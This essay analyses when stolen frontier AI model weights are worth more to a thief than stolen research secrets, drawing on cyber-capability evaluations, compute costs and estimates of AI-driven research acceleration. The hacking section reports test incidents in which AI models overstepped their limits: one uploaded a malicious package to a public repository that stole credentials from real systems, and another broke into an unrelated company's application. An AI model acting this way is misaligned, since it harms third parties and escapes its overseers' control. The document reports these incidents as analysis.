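Hacking is the clearest current case. Hackers look for flaws in software, called vulnerabilities, and write programs, called exploits, that use a flaw to do something the owner never allowed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a computing environment with no internet connection, asking the model in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and leaving it to work. Many copies ran in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Mythos found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in every major operating system and web browser. One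 was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers and other computers. Mythos wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a FreeBSD machine running a common file-sharing service, and nobody helped the model after the initial request.

Earlier models could find flaws but were poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump on tests led by university researchers. One test uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Mythos ran code of its own choosing in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions.

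Anthropic's staff wrote both accounts, though the makers of the Chrome test checked the results of that test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control completely, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took full control in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would beat good defences. Carlini and colleagues also reported that, after several thousand scans, Mythos still couldn't exploit any flaw in the core of the Linux operating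 system from another machine.

Accidents have since shown that the ability works outside simulations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, believing this was part of a simulation. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them, and the code took login credentials and got into more of the company's systems. In another test, an Anthropic research model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. These models reached whichever systems happened to be exposed, so the incidents are weak evidence about well-defended ones.

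Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a much stronger claim about such targets at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Later that month, an unnamed American official gave a milder account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

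The official's version is safer to rely on, because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him while arguing for mandatory tests of new models before release. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that social media users then shared his remark without its context. Even the milder account is serious, because Mythos can often write the exploit once it has found the flaw.

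On this evidence, a thief could immediately use Mythos against weakly defended organisations, and perhaps against some better-defended ones. Acting on a similar view, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorised users still reached Mythos through a contractor in April.

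Some of the public model's safeguards are separate from its weights, so a thief wouldn't have to retrain the model to remove them. For example, when a user asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, Anthropic's system sent the question to a less capable model. A thief running Fable 5 on their own chips would skip that step.

### How much compute does harm require?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a small group could do much with a stolen model. Some argue that dangerous uses would take hundreds of millions of dollars of compute, which is hard to buy in secret. Others reply that one good answer may be enough, because a group no longer needs the model once it has the instructions it lacked.

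In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the 2024 report on protecting weights, repeated the report's point that running a model costs very little compared with producing it. That is true of each answer, but the total cost of causing a particular harm also depends on how many answers it requires.

Current prices give a rough idea. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to three uses. For the search of an operating system, it gives what Carlini and colleagues spent on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview over OpenBSD, which is known for its security.

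| Use | Amount of work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One long technical answer | 10,000 tokens | $0.40 |
| One attempt to take over AISI's simulated network | Up to 100 million tokens | $800 to $4,000 |
| Searching one operating system for flaws | 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 |
| 10,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second for a year | 16 trillion tokens | $630 million |

A thief wouldn't pay Anthropic's profit margin but would probably run the model less efficiently, so the true costs could be several times higher or lower. That hardly matters, because the most expensive use costs more than a billion times as much as the cheapest.

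Both sides of the dispute are therefore right about some uses. The estimate of hundreds of millions applies to uses that need many copies of the model, such as running a research programme or automating much of an army's planning. The single answer applies when the thief lacks only a piece of knowledge. Hacking falls in between. A criminal gang could make ten attempts on a network like AISI's for at most $40,000, while a state making ten attempts on each of 1,000 such networks would pay up to $40 million.

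The thief must also pay for enough chips to hold the model. At Dean's estimate of two terabytes, the weights would fill the memory of ten chips with 200 gigabytes each. Those chips would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but much less to rent for a few days. An amateur with $1,000 might struggle, but anyone who can beat a leading laboratory's security can probably afford it. If the thief publishes the file, many people who could not have stolen it will be able to rent the chips to run it.

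### Weapons and military power

Help with building weapons needs the least compute, but it is less certain to work at once, because making a biological or chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. A stolen model would be decisive only for a group that had nearly everything else but lacked the information, or an expert to help when something went wrong. The case for treating this ability as already decisive depends on how many such groups exist, which is hard to know.

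If the model does supply what was missing, the other conditions are easy to meet. The answers cost almost nothing, and defences against a biological attack take far longer to prepare than a software fix. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore want governments to treat the weights of the most advanced models somewhat like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, and keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Anthropic's public model has safeguards for biology as well as hacking, so the company evidently considers the danger real enough to restrict what customers can do.

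A broad military advantage is much harder to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by suddenly destroying a rival's critical infrastructure with a cyberattack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat nuclear deterrence itself, perhaps by tracking every submarine or shooting down every missile.

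Apart from the cyberattack, stealing the weights would directly provide few of these advantages. A state that stole a highly capable model would still have to design, test, manufacture and deploy the submarine sensors, which would take further research and years of industrial work. It would also need chips, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many AI systems a country can run as well as on how good they are. The country that built the model would still have it, so a thief with fewer chips could at best reduce that country's lead.

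A theft that only narrows the lead could still be a very large loss. If a government was counting on its model to give it a strategic monopoly, a copy in a rival's hands might prevent that even if the rival never became dominant itself. Exclusive control of the weights can therefore be worth more to the government than a copy is to the thief, which matters for how much the government should spend on protecting them.

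### How long the advantage lasts

The best reason to doubt that stolen weights would stay decisive is that defenders can use the same abilities. Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos with fuzzers, programs that feed huge amounts of random input to software to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they have since become a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect the same in the long run, because developers will be able to find flaws before they publish their code.

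Equal ability also becomes easier to obtain. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which is consistent with the six-to-seven-month gap Barry measured between closed and open-weight models in hacking. Anthropic's lead over other leading laboratories may have been shorter still. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over AISI's simulated network in its best attempts. In June more than 100 security specialists told the US government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. Their letter probably understates the gap, because they were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models and the May results show that Mythos had a clear lead in writing complete exploits.

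Six months is a short lead for a country, but it can be long enough for a hacker to exploit many software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to publish the details. Someone who stole the model that April could have searched the same programs and used many of the same flaws for months.

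Publishing a fix doesn't end the danger either, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as possibly exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Organisations that install updates slowly would stay exposed for longer.

A hacker's access can also outlast the flaw that provided it. Nevo described the SolarWinds attack of 2019 to Rodriguez and Harris. Attackers, probably Russian spies, hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 of these for further attack, and had about 14 months of undetected access. People controlled each intrusion by hand. A group that could use a stolen model to run its intrusions might not have to be so selective.

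Nevo was most worried about harms that need only one use of a model. If someone can do "something terrible" with a model, it stays dangerous after a newer one is released. But if an equally dangerous open-weight model will appear within a year, protecting the weights delays the harm by less than a year. The delay is most valuable when defenders can use it to prepare, as they do in Project Glasswing. If they can't, it prevents only the harm that would have happened in those months, unless developers of open-weight models also decide to withhold the ability.

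Any one model gives only a temporary advantage in hacking, but a thief who stayed inside the laboratory could keep renewing it by stealing newer models. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026.

### Why one field can come first

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos became good at hacking through general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently, although Anthropic had not set out to give it that ability. Hacking also suits current models unusually well because success is easy to recognise. An exploit either takes control of the machine or fails, and software tools can confirm many kinds of flaw automatically. A thousand attempts are therefore useful even if only a few succeed. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

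AI research rarely gives such quick and clear results. An experiment can take a lot of compute, and it may be hard to tell whether a promising idea will still work in a much larger model. So a model could become decisive in hacking well before it can automate research, making weights critical in that field while secrets still matter more in general. In April 2026, a government that wanted to build better models than Anthropic's would probably have gained more from Anthropic's methods than from its weights, but one that wanted to break into foreign power companies that summer would have wanted the weights.

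Anthropic can restrict access to a model's hacking ability separately from its other abilities, but it can't store that ability separately, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. A laboratory must therefore protect the whole weights file as strictly as the model's most dangerous ability requires, starting when the first dangerous ability appears. It can't delay that date simply by choosing not to train a model to hack.

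## When a model can do AI research

A stolen hacking model helps a thief attack other people's computers, but a stolen model that can do AI research helps the thief build better models, which is otherwise the main reason to steal algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner feared this theft most because it could immediately bring a country far behind into the race. The country's progress would depend on how much research the model can do and how many chips the country has to run it on.

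### From stolen weights to new methods

A good deal of AI research is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, tests it on a small model and decides from the results whether to try it on a larger one. A rival laboratory whose stolen model could do most of this work would go about it as follows:

1. Load the weights onto its own chips and run many copies of the model.
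2. Give the copies its own training code and have them propose and program improvements.
3. Test the improvements on the rest of its chips and keep the ones that work.
4. Train a new model with the improved methods, and put copies of that model to work on the next one.

The rival's copies of the model will rediscover some of the methods the leader is hiding and may find others the leader missed. After a few rounds of this research, the rival has its own methods and no longer depends on the leader's secrets.

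In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the non-profit Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after a company has AI that can do all of its research, it will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson guesses that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest advances today, and imagines thousands or millions of copies of the AI joining them. A company that has just trained a leading model can run the copies on the chips it used for training, while someone who stole the model would have only the chips they had before.

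Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its own AI research five times faster. A country that stole the weights could use the model in its own laboratories, and Banerjee thinks this would make it much easier for a country that was behind to overtake the leader. At five times its old pace, a laboratory whose methods were a year out of date could make up that year in about ten weeks. It would still be behind, because OpenAI would have spent those ten weeks doing research with the same model and probably more chips.

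Without the research speed-up, Banerjee sees much less reason for a rival to steal a model. Selling access to it would probably lose money, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was better than anything on the market, OpenAI could release it and undercut the thief. Another country might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but not if an open-weight model nearly as good was a few months away.

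The theft in this example matters more because GPT-8 is unreleased. If OpenAI sold access to it, a rival could get much of the same help by opening an account, or could wait for an open-weight equivalent. A theft adds only the research help that the rival's researchers can't already get elsewhere. That gain is greatest for the models a laboratory keeps to itself, which may be the ones it has had least time to secure.

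### How much AI speeds up research today

Published estimates of the speed-up range from less than 2x to about 12x, mostly because people measure different things. *My picture of the present in AI*, which came out before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x by the time of writing. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that internal models made them about 12 times faster.

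People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier trial by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they were about 20 per cent slower with it. AI has improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much.

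Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else, then:

speed-up per researcher = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent coding. The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa found that changing this assumption hardly changes the answer. A bigger problem is that AI may write more lines for the same job, and researchers now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the approach.

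A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do, because their experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb that raises the speed-up per researcher to the power of 0.55 to get the overall speed-up, so if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, the laboratory progresses about 1.8 times as fast.

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

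METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it.

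The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the internal models rule that out.

Whether AI caused the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. A new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's baseline includes the arrival of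 reasoning models, so they can't account for all of the later change, but human researchers could have found another such method. The material that Anthropic removed from the published version includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

The assessment has other gaps. METR does not know how well scores on tasks with clear answers predict ability in messier work, and Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of the tests. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Most importantly for a thief, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". A laboratory that stole Anthropic's best model in October 2026 would therefore still have needed very good researchers to direct it.

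### How fast researchers must be for progress to double

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the speed-up in research labour is probably much larger than the speed-up in overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra progress has to come from better methods. In the earlier working figures, compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold. In orders of magnitude, compute contributes 0.70 a year and methods 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Doubling the total to 2.35 with the same growth in compute requires 1.65 from methods, about 3.5 times as much as before. Cotra's assumptions about the two shares give a slightly lower multiple of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is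 uncertain.

Finding methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the required gain. On Cotra's figures, that means four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, close to what Anthropic's staff report, though Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

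The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. On the working figures, before any allowance for harder discoveries, an acceleration of 2 times implies a labour speed-up of about 12 times, while an acceleration of 1.4 times implies only about 4 times. Unlike Cotra, Kwa goes straight from the speed of researchers to overall progress without first setting aside the contribution of larger training runs. The two estimates, 10 and 2.5, are therefore closer than they look. Kwa also used data from several months earlier.

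If Cotra is roughly right, Banerjee's fivefold speed-up is no longer hypothetical for research labour, but it is still hypothetical for research as a whole. A thief would gain the labour but would have to find the chips elsewhere.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR wrote that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts.

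A competitor could use that information even though none of it is a training recipe. A laboratory that knew which stage of training was improving fastest at Anthropic, or where Anthropic was stuck, would know what to use its own chips for. This is the same kind of knowledge as Fermi's graphite measurement. The removals suggest that in late 2026 Anthropic still thought its secrets were well worth protecting, even though its models were doing more and more of its research.

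Anthropic also had a reason to avoid bad publicity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

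This secrecy makes it harder to decide when to protect weights. The best sign that weights are becoming more valuable than secrets is a growing speed-up in research, but the detailed evidence for that is secret. In August, a government relying on public documents would have thought the speed-up was smaller than Anthropic privately thought it might be.

### Can research labour replace chips?

A rival that steals a research model gains labour but no chips. Whether this helps depends on how well labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, or σ. It is zero if extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels, and it rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other.

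Suppose a theft gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour and leaves its chips for experiments unchanged. If labour and chips were in balance and equally important before the theft, the effect on the laboratory's pace would be:

| Relation between labour and chips | σ | Pace after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can replace the other | 0 | No change |
| Each can partly replace the other | 1 | 3.2 times as fast |
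| Each can fully replace the other | Infinite | 5.5 times as fast |

Cotra's square rule is the middle case, since 3.2 is the square root of 10.

Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic about what labour can do. They ask whether AI that had fully automated AI research could keep speeding up its own progress without new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. A method that doubles a model's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, progress accelerates because each doubling comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows because good ideas run out faster than the number of researchers grows.

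To find out which is more likely, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. The software had probably improved faster, which in their model is enough for an explosion. They accept that a shortage of chips for experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress, but they expect better methods to let both experiments and training runs use less compute. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and colleagues guess that such an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten.

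Eth and Davidson's comparison may give researchers too much credit. Laboratories' chip supplies also grew enormously over the same years, so some of the improvement may have come from running more and larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the effects of labour and compute by estimating σ from data on AI companies' research compute and wages, but their two models produced opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute replace each other easily, so an explosion without more chips is plausible. The other model accounts for the growing amount of compute needed each year to run an experiment at the scale of the latest AI models. In that model, σ is about zero and extra labour achieves little without more chips.

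A laboratory with many clever researchers and few chips can make rapid progress if methods that work in small models nearly always work in large ones, but not if researchers have to test them at full scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small-scale experiments on known improvements and found some support for each possibility. Most improvements saved the same share of compute at every scale tested, but the few that mattered most saved a larger share as models grew.

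METR's findings are some evidence against a σ of zero. If extra labour were useless without more chips, AI could hardly have caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's progress while training compute grew at its usual rate. But this depends on METR's guess about how much AI contributed, and Anthropic may already have had plenty of chips for experiments. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much room there is for acceleration.

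Most of this debate concerns a leading laboratory, but a thief is more likely to face a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, chips for experiments, chips for running AI researchers, chips for training, and data as possible bottlenecks. Stealing the weights removes none of these completely. It eases the shortage of human labour, but the thief needs chips to run copies of the model, and those chips are then unavailable for experiments.

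When AI does nearly all research labour, σ matters much less to the comparison between a thief and the leader. A thief with a fifth of the leader's chips can run about a fifth as many copies of the model and a fifth as many experiments, so its research goes at about a fifth of the leader's pace whether or not labour can replace chips. The thief does somewhat better than this if larger research efforts waste more work because many researchers working at once duplicate one another's discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this duplication in its model.

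### A race after a theft

People who work on AI safety have debated the following example. A leading country has a model that can do 90 per cent of the tasks in AI research. At full speed, the country needs four months to build a much better model and another four to build a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. A rival has a fifth of its compute, so each step would take the rival 20 months. If the rival can't steal the first model, it will build its own equivalent in about 18 months.

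Neither side knows these times exactly. The leader thinks each step could take the rival from 5 to 80 months, and that the rival could have its own version of the first model in as few as 12 months. The table shows when each side would finish, in months from the theft. The "fast" row assumes the rival takes the shortest times the leader thinks possible.

| | Weights stolen | Weights safe |
|---|---|---|
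| Rival has the first model | 0 | 18 |
| Rival finishes, central estimate | 40 | 58 |
| Rival finishes, fast | 10 | 22 |
| Leader finishes at full speed | 8 | 8 |
| Leader finishes with half its compute on safety | 16 | 16 |

Under the central estimates, the leader wins easily with or without the theft. The theft shortens its very long lead by 18 months, but it could still use half its compute to make its systems safe and finish two years before the rival.

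If its weights are safe, the leader can spend half its compute on safety and still be six months ahead of the fastest rival it can reasonably imagine. If that rival has stolen the weights, the same choice could leave the leader six months behind. The leader could then expect to stay ahead only by working at nearly full speed, and its lead would be just two months. Its own work might also take twice as long as it expects.

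The rival is in a similar position. It knows less about the leader's progress and thinks the leader could finish each step in 1 to 16 months. If it expects a superintelligent opponent to be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons or overthrow its government, it also has a strong reason to hurry. Each side might be willing to slow down if the other did, but neither can check whether the other is spending half its compute on safety. Without the theft, the leader would have had at least another year to negotiate and develop ways of checking.

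The example probably exaggerates the chance that the rival would win. Much of the uncertainty is about how hard the steps are, which is the same for both sides. If the steps are easy, the leader will finish early as well, and the rival will still be five times slower. The rival can win only if something sets it apart, such as a discovery of its own, a hidden stock of chips or a willingness to skip tests. But governments would make these decisions under great pressure and with poor information, so fear of losing could do a lot of harm even if the chance of losing was small.

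The example may understate the threat to the leader in two other ways. First, research may slow down less than in proportion to compute, because large research efforts duplicate work. If a fifth of the compute gave the rival 45 per cent of the leader's pace (the square root of a fifth), each step would take it about 9 months. It would finish in month 18, only two months after the leader's careful plan. Second, the rival might steal more than once. If it copied the leader's second model in month 4, it would have only one 20-month step left and would finish in month 24 instead of month 40. Closing the security hole after the first theft therefore still matters a great deal.

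### Secrets held inside the weights

Besides using a stolen model to find new methods, a thief may be able to ask it for the company's existing methods, if the company trained it on internal documents. Banerjee thinks that online learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after the company starts using it, could have the same effect.

Current models reveal few such secrets. A reader of Banerjee's article objected that they don't reveal how they were trained, probably because that information wasn't in their training data. But a company that wants a model to do its research has a strong reason to include it. A new human researcher needs months to learn how a laboratory's code works, which ideas it has already tried and why some failed, so a model already trained on this information would be much more useful. Davidson told Transformer that lack of data may not hold back automated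 AI research, because laboratories can produce the data themselves, mostly examples of how people do such research. The best examples would come from their own staff and would contain many secrets.

A stolen model would reveal secrets unreliably, because models recall their training data imperfectly and sometimes make things up. The thief's researchers could not tell a real method from an invented one just by reading the model's answer. They could test it, though, and a short list of promising ideas would save them many experiments. The model might also have learned in general what tends to work, which would improve its suggestions even if it couldn't explain where they came from.

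A laboratory can limit this by keeping its secrets out of training and showing the model only the documents it needs for each task. The documents then stay on the laboratory's servers, where it can protect them separately. This would probably make the model a somewhat worse researcher, which a laboratory in a close race might not accept. It could instead train a special version on internal documents and never sell it. That would keep the secrets from customers and from anyone who stole the public model, but the special version would be an extremely attractive target.

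Someone who steals the weights of a research-capable model trained on a laboratory's secrets gets research labour and a large part of those secrets at once. This weakens the idea of choosing which asset to protect first. RAND uses separate scales for weights and secrets, but a laboratory that trained on its secrets would have to protect the weights at least as well as the documents that went into them. That protection would have to start with the first training run that included the documents, which could be well before the model was able to do research by itself.

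### Would secure weights encourage a race?

Some people who worry about AI think better security could make things worse. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one or gain a military advantage from it, so hardly anyone would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security moves the real world a little closer to the second extreme.

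The post describes it as puzzling that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI, even though state spies could almost certainly steal from any of the leading companies. Investors apparently believed either that theft was less likely than security specialists think or that it wouldn't cost them much. The second belief is reasonable for ordinary models, since Banerjee expects a thief to struggle to compete with the company it stole from. If weak security has not discouraged investment so far, somewhat better security is unlikely to encourage much more.

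The objection is more serious when applied to governments. A country that fears its rival may have a decisive model, and can't find out, may race harder than it would if it knew. Spies who can copy the rival's models provide that knowledge, and a country that expects to catch up by theft has less to fear from falling behind. On this view, the situation is most stable when the major powers can all steal each other's models. Similarly, knowing how many nuclear weapons the other side has can calm an arms race.

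Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because stealing a model to inspect it, unlike counting a rival's warheads, gives you the model itself. If the model can do research, you can use it to build a better one. A few thousand warheads are also enough for almost any purpose, so countries eventually have no reason to race for more, but a country that obtains a research model and doesn't use it may soon face a country that used one. In the worked example, the rival learned exactly how good the leader's model was by stealing it, and both sides still had more reason to hurry than before.

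Governments could also learn about each other's models without being able to copy them. One proposal is to let rivals query a model through a controlled service while the owner keeps the weights. The owner would have to prove that it is offering its best model and hasn't deliberately weakened it. Nobody has a reliable way to do this between hostile states, so the objection has some merit, but inspection could at least reassure a rival without giving it the model.

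The timing of security matters more here than whether a company has it at all. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it at once. The American government would almost certainly step in and secure the company. Its next models would be safe from theft, but China would already have the research speed-up, and the United States would feel it had to race to stay ahead. If the security had been ready before the model, the United States could have had a longer lead and more room to slow down. Even people who expect a secure leader to race should prefer early security, because when security arrives just after the theft, the leader has an incentive to race and its rival is able to race too.

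Some sceptics doubt that this option exists, because they think nobody can protect a file from a determined state when thousands of people need access to the system that uses it, as they do with any model on public sale. That is a stronger argument against starting late than against trying, and it applies less to an internal research model, which far fewer people need to use. *Hot Take* also does not consider misuse, and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

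## Calculating when stolen weights are worth more than stolen secrets

Stolen secrets and a stolen research model both improve a rival laboratory's methods, so both thefts can be measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The calculation below is a rough simplification that uses five quantities. It is not a published model, and its numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Symbol | Meaning |
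|---|---|
| r | Ordinary progress in methods: 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about a factor of three |
| L | The thief's lag in methods, in years of ordinary progress |
| m | How many times faster the thief's research goes with the stolen model, on the thief's own chips |
| n | How many times faster it goes with the best model the thief already has |
| t | Years until the thief could get an equally good model without stealing it |

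The speed-ups m and n measure the pace of research as a whole, including the time experiments take but not any gain from buying more chips. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses the same measure. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

A single theft of secrets closes the thief's lag once. Stolen weights raise the thief's pace from r × n to r × m a year, and the advantage lasts for t years. In orders of magnitude:

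value of stolen secrets = r × L

value of stolen weights = r × (m − n) × t

The two are equal when:

(m − n) × t = L

The pace of ordinary progress cancels out of the comparison. If methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, both thefts are worth more, but their relative value changes only if the faster pace also changes the thief's lag or how long the stolen model stays ahead.

### Four cases

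Suppose the thief's methods are one year out of date, so that stealing all of the leader's secrets is worth 0.5 orders of magnitude.

| Situation | m | n | t | Weights | Secrets | Worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a little with coding | 1.1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.5 | Secrets |
| AI does much of the research | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| AI does nearly all of the research | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Weights |
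| AI does much of the research, and good open-weight models exist | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.5 | Secrets |

When AI helps only a little with coding, the stolen model makes the thief's methods about 9 per cent more efficient over nine months, while the stolen secrets make them three times more efficient immediately. When AI does nearly all of the research, six months with the stolen model improves their efficiency by a factor of 100.

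The two situations with a speed-up of 3 differ in what the thief already has and in how soon it could get an equal model without stealing it. If the thief has no useful model and would need six months to get an equal one, stealing the weights is worth as much as stealing a year of secrets. If it can download a model that speeds up its research 2.5 times, and could get one equal to the stolen model in three months, the weights are worth only about an eighth as much. A laboratory therefore also needs to know what its rivals can download or rent, because it will overestimate what a thief would gain if it looks only at how much its own model speeds up research.

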